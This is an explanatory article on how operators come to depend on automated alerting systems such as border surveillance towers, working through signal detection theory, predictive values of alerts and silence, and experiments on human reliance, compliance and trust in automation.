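# How operators come to depend on automated alerts, and what happens when the alerts stay silent

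## What an alert says and what silence says

Surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border have sometimes given no alert for rafts under tarpaulins, according to Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review investigation.

The towers are an example of an alerting system, an automated system that watches for a kind of event and signals a human when it detects signs of one. Hospitals use alerting systems to monitor patients, road authorities use them to find stopped vehicles, and grid companies use them to catch faults. The operator is the person who receives the alerts and has to act on them. Few operators could watch every camera or instrument without a break, so the system watches for them while they do other work. Researchers call responding to an alert compliance, and taking silence as a sign that nothing is happening reliance.

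A silent alert system may have detected nothing, missed an event, or broken down. How much an operator can safely infer from silence depends on a few quantities, most of which come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise.

### From the sensor to the operator

In an alerting system, software analyses raw data, such as a camera feed, a radar return or an instrument reading, and determines whether to send an alert. The operator then decides how to respond. Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021) describes this sequence in towers developed by the defence company Anduril. Radar and cameras pick up a moving object, Anduril's Lattice software classifies it, for example as a human or a bird, and the system alerts Border Patrol agents, who can choose whether to investigate.

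Raw data are often ambiguous. A person at long range in poor light can look like an animal, and a bush in the wind can look like a person. Put simply, the software scores how closely the data resemble the event and sends an alert only when the score passes a set threshold. The operator gets the same silence whether the score fell just short of the threshold or was close to zero.

Researchers simulate the operator's position by giving people two tasks at once. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), 60 students operated a simulated mining drill by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, which earned them three minerals a second. A cart in a second, hidden window turned red when it was ready, and responding to a red cart earned another 100 minerals. A tone sounded whenever the automation detected a ready cart. The students could also check the cart without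 waiting for the tone, but they had to leave the drill and switch windows to do so.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 participants order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while containers of finished product passed a control station, one every eight seconds. A light marked each container as faulty (red) or sound (green). Participants had to decide whether to repair each container, and they could not check the measurements behind the light.

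Border Patrol agents fall somewhere between these two groups. They have camera feeds to check, but Uno TV reports that a single agent may be responsible for dozens of cameras on the older towers, along with radios, sensors and other tasks.

### Four outcomes

In any period, an event either occurs or does not, and the system either alerts or stays silent. A *hit* is an alert during an event, and a *miss* is an event with no alert. A *false alarm* is an alert with no event, and *correct silence* is the absence of both.

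These terms describe only the system's output, not what people do next. If a tower alerts and no agent comes, the alert still counts as a hit. A death near a tower can therefore follow either a hit or a miss, and the MIT Technology Review investigation could not establish in each case whether the system had failed to detect the person or nobody had responded in time.

Suppose a tower watches a stretch of border for 10,000 periods of equal length, and someone crosses in 200 of them. The tower alerts in 88% of the periods with a crossing and in 5% of the periods without one.

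| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 176 hits | 24 misses | 200 |
| No crossing | 490 false alarms | 9,310 correct silences | 9,800 |
| Total | 666 | 9,334 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is how often the event occurs in the periods watched, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. It depends on the place and the season, not the tower's design.

The rows of the table describe the detector. The *hit rate* is the share of events that produce an alert (176 of 200, or 88%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of event-free periods that produce one (490 of 9,800, or 5%). An engineer who knew in advance which periods contained a crossing could measure both. These figures are invented, but the resulting miss rate of 12% is plausible. According to Uno TV, several agents estimated that in the early years the towers failed to register 10 to 15% of the events they should have detected.

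An operator sees only an alert or silence and has to infer whether a crossing is probably occurring, which requires reading the table by column. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silent periods in which no event is occurring. For the invented tower, the PPV is 176 out of 666, or about 26%, and the NPV is 9,310 out of 9,334, or about 99.7%.

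The false-alarm rate is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. The tower's false-alarm rate is only 5%, yet almost three in four of its alerts are false, because 5% of 9,800 quiet periods gives 490 false alerts, while 88% of 200 crossings gives only 176 true ones. Wiczorek and Manzey, citing 1997 work by Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, note that even a highly sensitive detector can have a low PPV when the events are rare.

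### Moving the threshold

A designer who wants fewer misses can lower the threshold so that the system sends alerts on weaker evidence. The system then catches more of the faint or half-hidden events, but it also sends more alerts for bushes and cattle. Raising the threshold does the reverse. With the same sensors and software, the designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

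Signal detection theory separates a detector's threshold from its quality, which is measured by d′ ("d-prime"). In the standard version, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the system alerts just as often without an event as with one. Better cameras or software can raise d′, but moving the threshold does not change it.

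Zuniga and colleagues designed four automated systems for their experiment, all with a d′ of 2.32 but with different balances between misses and false alarms. The most cautious system had a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the most liberal had 91% and 15%. The table below applies the four pairs of rates to the invented stretch of border, with 200 crossings in 10,000 periods.

| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
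|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 3% | 66 | 294 | 31% | 99.3% |
| 75% / 5% | 50 | 490 | 23% | 99.5% |
| 85% / 10% | 30 | 980 | 15% | 99.7% |
| 91% / 15% | 18 | 1,470 | 11% | 99.8% |

Going from the top row to the bottom prevents 48 misses and adds 1,176 false alarms, or roughly 25 false alarms for each extra crossing detected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each error does. Zuniga and colleagues give the example of software that helps radiologists find tumours, where a missed cancer can kill the patient and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that is expensive and often dangerous. At the border, a false alarm takes up some of an agent's time, while a miss can lead to a death if the person crossing is in distress. This difference is a reason to set a low threshold, but not so low that agents get more alerts than they can answer.

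Misses fall by almost three quarters from the top row to the bottom, but the NPV rises by only half a percentage point. An operator who judged the four systems only by how often their silence was correct would have great difficulty telling them apart.

### The chance of an event during silence

The reason lies in the formula for the chance that an event is occurring when the system is silent. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. A share p of all periods contains an event, and the system stays silent in a share 1 − h of those, so events with silence make up p(1 − h) of all periods. A share 1 − p contains no event, and the system stays silent in a share 1 − f of those, so correct silence makes up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance of an event given silence is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

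P(event | silence) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The NPV is one minus this figure. For the invented tower, this figure is (0.02 × 0.12) / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0024 / (0.0024 + 0.931), which is about 0.0026, or one silent period in 389.

So silence carries some information. The chance of a crossing in a given period is one in 50 before an operator looks at the tower's output, and silence lowers it to one in 389. But most of the 99.7% chance that a silent period has no crossing comes from the rarity of crossings, since 98% of periods have none anyway.

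If someone unplugs the tower, its hit rate and false-alarm rate both drop to zero and it misses all 200 crossings, but its NPV is still 98%. Overall accuracy, the share of all periods in which the system's output is correct, is an even worse guide. The working tower is correct in 9,486 of 10,000 periods, or about 95%, while the unplugged tower is correct in 98% because it never gives a false alarm. On a quieter stretch with one crossing in every 1,000 periods, an unplugged tower would have an NPV of 99.9%, which is higher than the working tower's NPV on the busier stretch.

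The predictive values also depended on the base rate in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment. They used one alarm system throughout, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and varied the base rate of faulty containers between 0.05 and 0.8. As the base rate rose, the PPV rose from about 0.10 to about 0.90. By the formula above, the NPV would have fallen from about 98% to about 43%, so a green light would have gone from almost always right to wrong more often than not. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that their design altered the NPV too, but they analysed only the responses to alarms.

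An operator can therefore be correct to treat any single silence as safe while the system misses a substantial share of what it is there to catch. In the invented example, no one crosses in 99.7% of the tower's 9,334 silent periods, but the 24 crossings it misses are about one in eight of the 200 that occur. The NPV is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to look up from other work in the next few minutes, but an agency answerable for everyone who crosses needs the miss rate, which it cannot get from a record of quiet shifts. A few spot checks would not help much either. A supervisor who reviewed the footage from 100 randomly chosen silent periods would have about a 77% chance of finding no misses.

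### Three things silence can mean

Usually silence means that nothing happened. In the invented example this is true of 9,310 of the 9,334 silent periods.

Silence can also mean that the system missed the event even though the equipment was running normally. The sensors may be unable to pick the event up, as when a tarpaulin over a raft hides the people from the camera, or the event may fall below what the software requires for an alert. The software can also misclassify people who are in plain view. Uno TV reports that, according to people familiar with the border towers, the algorithms sometimes mistook groups of people for cattle.

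The remaining possibility is that the system is not working. If a camera has failed, a link is down or the software has stopped, no event would produce an alert. Such failures are not unusual at the border. Uno TV reports that some of the cameras on the older towers tend to be out of order. GovTech (2026) reported that, after a leaked internal memo revealed problems with the towers, a government official blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs.

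The formula above assumes a working system, but it can be extended to one that is sometimes down. If the system is down for a share q of the time, and breakdowns are unrelated to when people cross, its effective hit rate is h(1 − q) and its effective false-alarm rate is f(1 − q). Suppose the invented tower is down a tenth of the time. Its effective hit rate falls from 88% to about 79%, and its expected misses rise from 24 to about 42. The NPV falls only from 99.7% to 99.6%, a change that no operator would notice from experience.

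A long run of silence is better evidence of a breakdown than a single silent period, especially when false alarms are frequent. The invented tower alerts in 666 of 10,000 periods, or about once in 15. If alerts arrive independently, a working tower would stay silent through a given stretch of 50 periods only about 3% of the time, so an operator who saw such a gap would have reason to check the equipment. If engineers eliminated every false alarm and kept the hit rate at 88%, the tower would alert in only 176 periods, and it would stay silent through such a stretch about 41% of the time even when working properly.

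## Reliance and compliance: two ways of depending on a system

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from Joachim Meyer, then at Ben-Gurion University. For *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), he had students do a sorting task that resembled running a production plant. They had to detect a visual signal while an indicator either warned them or stayed silent. The validity of the warnings differed between groups, but students only partly adjusted to it and kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, one for when it warns and one for when it does not.

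### Why the two should be independent

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analysed how operators should respond to warnings. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, summarise the result: of the two predictive values, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV.

1. When operators decide what to do, they know whether the system has alerted or stayed silent.
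2. The best response depends on how likely an event is at that moment, and on the costs of responding to nothing and of ignoring a real event.
3. After an alert, the chance of an event is the PPV. After silence, it is one minus the NPV.
4. If the costs stay the same, the PPV alone determines whether to comply, and the NPV alone determines whether to rely.

In the invented border tower example, suppose ignoring a real crossing is L times as bad as making a needless trip. The tower gives 176 true alerts and 490 false ones, so answering alerts is worthwhile if 176 × L is more than 490, or L is above 2.8. It stays silent during 24 crossings and 9,310 periods without one, so going out to check during silence is worthwhile only if L is above 388. An agency that considers an ignored crossing as bad as 100 needless trips should therefore want its agents to answer every alert and not to check during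 silence.

If the tower's false-alarm rate triples to 15% and its hit rate stays at 88%, the first threshold rises from 2.8 to about 8.4, while the second falls only from 388 to 347. More false alarms mean fewer correct silences, which lowers the NPV, but only very slightly when events are rare. A rational agent would therefore trust this tower's alerts less but trust its silence almost as much as before.

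The argument assumes that operators know both predictive values. Operators who have to learn them from experience might reasonably take a string of false alarms as a sign that the detector is poor in every respect. To test independence fairly, experimenters therefore have to tell participants what kind of errors to expect or give them enough feedback to find out.

### Where pilots look while the aid is silent

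The link between false alarms and compliance is the less controversial half of the theory. In *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport security screeners, Huegli (2021) treats it as well established that compliance depends on the positive predictive value (PPV). Operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

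Reliance is harder to study, and much of the early evidence comes from simulated drones. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. They flew a drone from point to point, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. People who distrust the aid's silence have to keep looking at the gauges, which leaves less time to search for targets, so poor search performance can indicate low reliance.

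An aid's false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and its misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent of each other". However, their participants typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind, and the measures of the other tasks were not sensitive enough to rule out a smaller effect of false alarms on reliance.

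*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured attention more directly by tracking eye movements. The researchers divided 39 student pilots among four conditions: no aid, a perfect aid, and two aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. Over ten system failures, the false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone aid missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots with an imperfect aid knew which error was more common, but not how common it was.

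| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the ground image in quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The first two rows concern reliance. Pilots with a perfect aid gave the gauges less than half the attention that unaided pilots did, and spent more time on the ground image. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than unaided pilots did. Despite the extra checking, they detected fewer failures than unaided pilots when busy inspecting a target (58% against 92%).

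The third row, which concerns compliance, shows how long pilots took to turn to the gauges after an alert, or after the failure itself if they had no aid. Pilots with the miss-prone aid did so as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the misses had not made them doubt the alerts. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. They then spent about 7.5 more seconds checking whether the alert was true.

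Most of this fits Meyer's theory, except that users of the false-alarm-prone aid spent 11.3% of their time on the gauges, about twice as much as users of the perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made these pilots distrust the aid in general. The evidence is thin, since each group had only about ten pilots and the one missed failure justified some checking.

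### An experiment in which silence was always right

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) describes a stronger test. Thirty-two students did a joystick task that needed constant attention while also monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed, meaning it went out of its safe range, in half of them. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group had a false-alarm-prone aid, which caught all 40 failures but also alerted in 32 of the 40 trials without one. A fourth had a miss-prone aid, which never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

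The false-alarm-prone aid thus had a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%, and the miss-prone aid had the reverse. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, because the aid's silence was never wrong.

The joystick scores of the false-alarm-prone group indicate that they kept looking at it. Before any failure or alert in a trial, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and between 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. When Dixon and colleagues examined only the trials in which nothing happened and the aid stayed silent, the false-alarm-prone group still did reliably worse than the group with the perfect aid.

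Misses had no matching effect on compliance. After a true alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone aid, 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. False alarms therefore seemed to damage both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

The miss-prone group also caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. They had been warned that it would miss some, often saw it do so, and had the gauge in front of them. Few operators of real alerting systems work under these conditions.

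The design has a weakness as a test of reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid alerted in 72 of 80 trials, so the students using it could expect to check the gauge in nine trials out of ten. They may have looked at it early to prepare for the next alert, not because they distrusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and doubted it, because these students took longer to decide after an alert. But anyone who has to verify an alert will be slower than someone who can just believe it, even if they looked at the gauge early. The large number of alerts may also have disrupted the joystick task, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge.

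### Do people distrust silence because they notice false alarms?

Dixon and colleagues also proposed an explanation based on salience, or how noticeable an error is. Operators who respond to a false alarm immediately see that the system was wrong. They may discover a miss much later, or never. If people judge a system by the errors they notice, false alarms will lower their general opinion of it more than misses will, and this may then affect how they respond when the system is silent.

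Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Half of the grids contained a 3. Before each grid, a red cue indicated a 3 or a green cue indicated none, and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. For two groups, the cues had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. For the other two, they had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%.

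The researchers measured how each cue changed the students' *decision cutoff*, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target. Signal detection theory calculates it from the student's own hit rate and false-alarm rate:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Reliance is the cutoff after a green cue minus the cutoff with no cue. Suppose a student without cues reports a target in 70% of the images that contain one and in 30% of those that do not. The cutoff is zero. If those figures fall to 50% and 16% after a green cue, the cutoff rises to about 0.5, so reliance is about 0.5. A reliance of zero would mean the green cue had not changed the cutoff. Compliance is the corresponding drop in the cutoff after a red cue.

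Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was 75% or 95%, as Meyer's theory predicts. Reliance, however, depended on the PPV. Students relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct but did not when only 75% were, although the green cues were equally accurate in both groups. The best cutoff after a green cue with an NPV of 90% would be ln(0.9/0.1)/1.4, or about 1.6, for someone with an unaided d′ of 1.4, which is roughly what students in the less accurate conditions achieved after practice. By that standard, the students ignored a good deal of useful information.

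Participants generally underused the cues. In the last block, groups whose cues had a 75% predictive value reached a d′ of 1.46, while copying the cue would have given 1.93. Groups whose cues had a 95% value reached 2.39, against 3.03 for the cue alone. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people similarly moved their cutoff in the direction the aid indicated, but not far enough.

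Since every error was visible, the simple version of the salience explanation cannot account for these results. Wiczorek and colleagues allow that people may still pay more attention to an alert than to its absence, even when the screen indicates both. The experiment also replaced silence with a green light, so it cannot show how people respond when a system gives no output. False alarms may have a larger effect in such systems, where misses are harder to notice.

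In 2011, Rice and McCarley compared the two kinds of error in simulated baggage screening. They also made false alarms and misses look alike, and the false-alarm-prone aids still led to more disuse. The difference shrank when the aid did not announce its false alarms with an explicit message, so salience explains only part of the effect.

The main alternative explanation is that people fear missing an event more than they fear responding to a false alert. Any loss of confidence in the system would then make them start checking when it is silent. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reliance fell by about a quarter when the NPV dropped from 98% to 93%, while compliance fell by as much only when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%. However, the two drops are more similar when measured by errors, since the share of silences that were wrong rose from 2% to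 7% and the share of alerts that were false rose from 10% to 30%, so each roughly tripled.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, looked for this fear of missing events by changing the cover story for the digit task. They told some of their 72 students that they were screening for cancer and others that they were sorting two kinds of tissue. Under both stories, students gained ten points for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and could give up two to see an image again before answering. A second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

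With a false-alarm-prone aid, students in the cancer version often looked again after both kinds of cue, while students in the tissue version did so much less. Even when each kind of cue was correct 80% of the time, students checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as evidence that people are especially reluctant to miss something, but they do not consider the question settled. The difference in how often students checked the two cues did not vary significantly with the type of aid, so the experiment is better evidence that people are generally wary of silence than that false alarms affect this wariness.

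Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate the finding that false alarms have a stronger effect than misses, using another simulated baggage-screening task. People reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, but there was no general asymmetry between misses and false alarms in either response times or accuracy.

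Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, even found a case in which more false alarms helped performance on a concurrent tracking task. Student pilots did the task while an aid warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. The aid was 75% reliable in both experiments, but the first version made ten misses and ten false alarms, and the second made four misses and sixteen false alarms. As the aid became more prone to false alarms, compliance fell and tracking improved.

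The predictive values help explain why. Between the two versions, the NPV rose from 71% to 82%, while the PPV fell only from 78% to 72%. The pilots therefore had more reason to trust silence and only slightly less reason to trust alerts, and their behaviour changed accordingly. In the experiments where false alarms did harm reliance, the gap in PPV was much wider: 56% against 100% for Dixon and colleagues, and 75% against 95% for Wiczorek and colleagues. Independence may hold roughly for small changes in the PPV and fail for large ones, although no single experiment has tested both.

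If false alarms affect reliance as well as compliance, reducing them has a side effect. Suppose engineers raise a border tower's PPV, the share of its alerts that are correct, from 26% to 90%. Agents would answer alerts more readily, as intended, but they might also check the camera feeds less when the tower is silent, even though it still misses as many crossings as before.

### Why reliance is harder to observe

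Compliance is easier to observe than reliance. Each alert occurs at a known time, so researchers can record whether the operator responded, how quickly, and whether they checked the raw data first. Reliance mostly consists of not doing something. An agent who takes no action during a quiet hour may have trusted the tower to send an alert if anyone appeared, or may have watched the feed the whole time and seen nobody.

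Researchers therefore use several indirect measures, each with its own weakness:

- **Gaze** shows how often people look at the raw data while the system is silent. It is the most direct measure, but people can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, as the miss-prone group's poor detection rate suggests.
- **Performance on another task** shows whether watching the raw data is using up attention. Frequent alerts can disrupt the other task too, which is why Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only before an alert sounded.
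- **Response time** can show whether people decide faster when the system indicates that all is well. This needs a task in which they answer on every trial, and most operators give no answer to silence.
- **The decision cutoff** shows how much the absence of an alert changes people's judgement. It takes many trials with known answers, including trials without any aid for comparison.

These measures do not always agree. In the digit experiment, response times and the cutoff showed the same effect of the PPV on reliance, but the students' ratings of their own confidence did not. How much operators say they trust a quiet system may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they check it.

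The clearest test of reliance is an event the system misses, because an operator who relies completely on its silence will not respond. The cause of a failure to respond can still be uncertain, since an operator who was watching may have overlooked the event. A good system also rarely misses events, so an agency could wait a long time for enough misses to judge how far its operators rely on it.

### When an aid is worse than none

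An imperfect aid can still be useful, so researchers have tried to find how reliable an aid must be to help. The best-known estimate comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 literature review. Wickens and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the review, put the threshold at about 70% reliability, and Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75%, or a d′ of 1.35. Below the threshold, people may keep depending on the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

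Reliability here means overall accuracy. The two figures that Wickens and Colcombe give match only under certain conditions. If events occur in half of all cases and the aid makes as many misses as false alarms, 75% reliability means a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, which gives a d′ of 1.35. These assumptions are reasonable for many laboratory tasks, but not for monitoring a border at night.

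The kind of error also matters. Both imperfect aids in the joystick experiment were 60% reliable, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures significantly less well than students with no aid (d′ of 2.04 against 3.03). Those with the miss-prone aid had a d′ of 2.61, which did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Workload matters too. In the eye-movement study, all four groups detected every failure during quiet periods, and the unreliable aids hurt performance when the pilots were busy, when an aid would be most useful.

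Even an aid above the threshold does not always help. In the digit experiment, the aids with one predictive value of 75% and the other of 90% were correct in about 81% of trials. After some practice, the students did not do significantly better with these aids than without them.

For rare events, a threshold based on overall reliability is of little use, since even the unplugged tower would pass it.

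## How operators learn to trust silence

An agent new to a border tower must judge its reliability from a description of its purpose, colleagues' opinions, and what happens on shift, because the agent has no table of its hits and misses. None of these sources includes misses that nobody discovers, so the agent can come to depend on the tower's silence more than is justified.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

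Much of the research on this kind of dependence starts from trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behaviour and apply the word to any use of automation, including leaving a pump to an automatic controller.

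Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An agent who distrusts a tower may still fail to check its camera feed because the radio keeps interrupting, while one who trusts it may check anyway because a supervisor insists.

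Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It can also be more or less *specific* to a function or a moment. An agent with highly specific trust might rely on a tower's silence on a clear night but not in a dust storm, and might expect the tower to report people on foot but not rafts under tarpaulins.

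According to Lee and See, operators base their trust on three kinds of information: how well the system has performed (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). A new operator may know only the purpose. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly from the start, before they had seen much of its performance.

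Operators can learn how an alert system works from its alerts, even unnecessary ones. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) put 64 people in a driving simulator, most of them with a collision warning system. Two of the systems gave 17 warnings each, of which only five came with a real threat (a PPV of 29%). One gave its 12 needless warnings during harmless events, such as a vehicle parking, so drivers could see what had set it off. The other gave its 12 at random. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, while the understandable ones increased both, although the two systems had the same PPV.

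A driver who gets a warning about a parking car learns roughly what the system responds to. The driver learns much less from silence on an empty road, because the system would be silent there whether or not it was working.

### Does trust explain reliance?

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports a test of whether errors lower trust and whether lower trust makes people depend on a system less. The 88 participants did a simulated flight task while using a signalling system. Each participant worked with the system at 90% and at 60% reliability, and its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The researchers also divided participants into high-risk and low-risk groups, and asked them to rate their trust in the system's performance, process and purpose.

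As Meyer's theory predicts, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether errors affected behaviour through trust. They checked whether errors changed the trust ratings, and whether those ratings predicted behaviour after accounting for the error rate. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

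Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), proposes that trust matters only when operators face a noticeable choice about whether to depend on the system and recognise the risk of not doing so. An alert presents that choice, since the operator must either respond or carry on. Silence calls for no decision, so an operator may go for hours without considering whether to believe it.

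In the high-risk group, false alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but they did affect it indirectly, through trust in the system's process. This result is compatible with the spillover from false alarms to reliance that some earlier experiments found. The analysis cannot prove that trust causes compliance, because the researchers varied the errors and the risk but only measured trust.

Trust does not always explain compliance, either. In the simulated chemical plant, Wiczorek and Manzey found that participants' estimates of the PPV predicted how often they responded to alarms (a correlation of 0.65). Trust in the alarms correlated less strongly with responses (0.35) and did not mediate the effect. Trust ratings were lowest when half the alarms were true, and higher when only a tenth were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alarms were. That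 would explain the higher ratings, because an alarm that is nearly always false is easy to interpret.

These findings complicate the common advice to "calibrate" operators' trust. If trust has little influence on reliance, a briefing that lowers agents' trust in a tower may not make them check its feed more often. Giving them time to check it, or requiring scheduled checks, could help more.

An agent deciding whether to believe a silent tower at a given moment should match their trust to its negative predictive value (NPV). But when crossings are rare, the NPV barely differs between good and bad towers, so trust that tracks it will have poor resolution however carefully the agent forms it. Trust that tracked the miss rate would separate good towers from bad ones, but operators seldom get the information they would need to form it.

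### Misses that never come to light

Wiczorek and Manzey gave their participants unusually good feedback. Before the main experiment, each one practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong response, including when they ignored a faulty container that the system had passed. Their estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV) afterwards rose almost in line with the true values, although they overestimated the lowest and underestimated the two highest.

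A border agent gets feedback mainly on alerts. An agent who answers one and finds only cattle concludes that it was a false alarm, though someone may have crossed and left before the agent arrived. When there is no alert, the agent usually doesn't go out to check, and learns of a miss only from something else, such as footprints, a rescue call, a body, or a colleague who happened to be watching the feed.

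In the running example, the tower detects 176 of 200 crossings and misses 24. If the agents learn of every hit but only one miss in ten, they will know of 176 hits and, on average, 2.4 misses. They would then estimate a miss rate of 2.4 out of 178.4, or about 1.3%, when the true rate is 12%.

More generally, if h is the hit rate and r is the share of misses that come to light:

Apparent miss rate = r(1 − h) / [h + r(1 − h)]

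| Share of misses that come to light | Known misses | Apparent miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 12 | 6.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 12% |

The same effect can hide large differences between systems. If agents learned of one miss in ten, a worse tower that missed 40% of crossings would appear to miss about 6%. It would seem about as good as the original tower would at a site where agents learned of half the misses.

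Agents who knew that r was 0.1 could correct for it by dividing the 2.4 known misses by 0.1 to get 24. But to know r, they would need a separate record of who had crossed, and with that record they could count the misses directly.

This gets worse because r depends partly on how often the agents watch the feed, which is one way to discover misses. Suppose that in the first year they check often enough to find half of them, and see an apparent miss rate of 6.4%. Encouraged by this, they check less, and the next year they find only one in ten. The apparent rate falls to 1.3%, so the tower seems to have improved almost fivefold even though it hasn't changed. Lee and See describe the same loop in general terms, noting that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occur occasionally.

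Individual agents see even fewer misses than the group does. If ten agents share the work equally, and only one of them learns of each discovered miss, any given agent has about a 79% chance of having learned of none. Most of the team could therefore honestly report that they had never known the tower to miss anything.

When operators do notice a fault, it can have a large effect, and Lee and See note that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to shape people's trust in it. In experiments by Lee and Moray, a fault reduced trust most at first, and the effect then faded. A model with this gradual adjustment accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how much operators used the automation. If agents react similarly, a death near a silent tower would make them wary at first, but less so as quiet shifts accumulated. The comparison is loose, however, because those experiments used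 automatic controllers, whose faults are easier to notice than a missed crossing.

Operators' early experience of a system also affects how much they trust it. Lee and See cite work by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined than when it started low and improved. A tower that worked well when new and later deteriorated might therefore keep more of its operators' trust than its current performance justifies.

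Operators can keep relying on a system after being told about its weaknesses. According to Lee and See, people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and their trust can grow if they find a way to work around it. Agents who knew that a tower often failed to detect covered rafts could watch the river themselves and still depend on the tower elsewhere.

### How organisations build dependence

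Operators form their views partly from what other people tell them. Lee and See describe how reputation and gossip shape trust among people who have no direct experience of a system. In an experiment they cite by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. A new agent could likewise hear from colleagues that the tower never misses anyone, when those colleagues know only that few misses have come to light.

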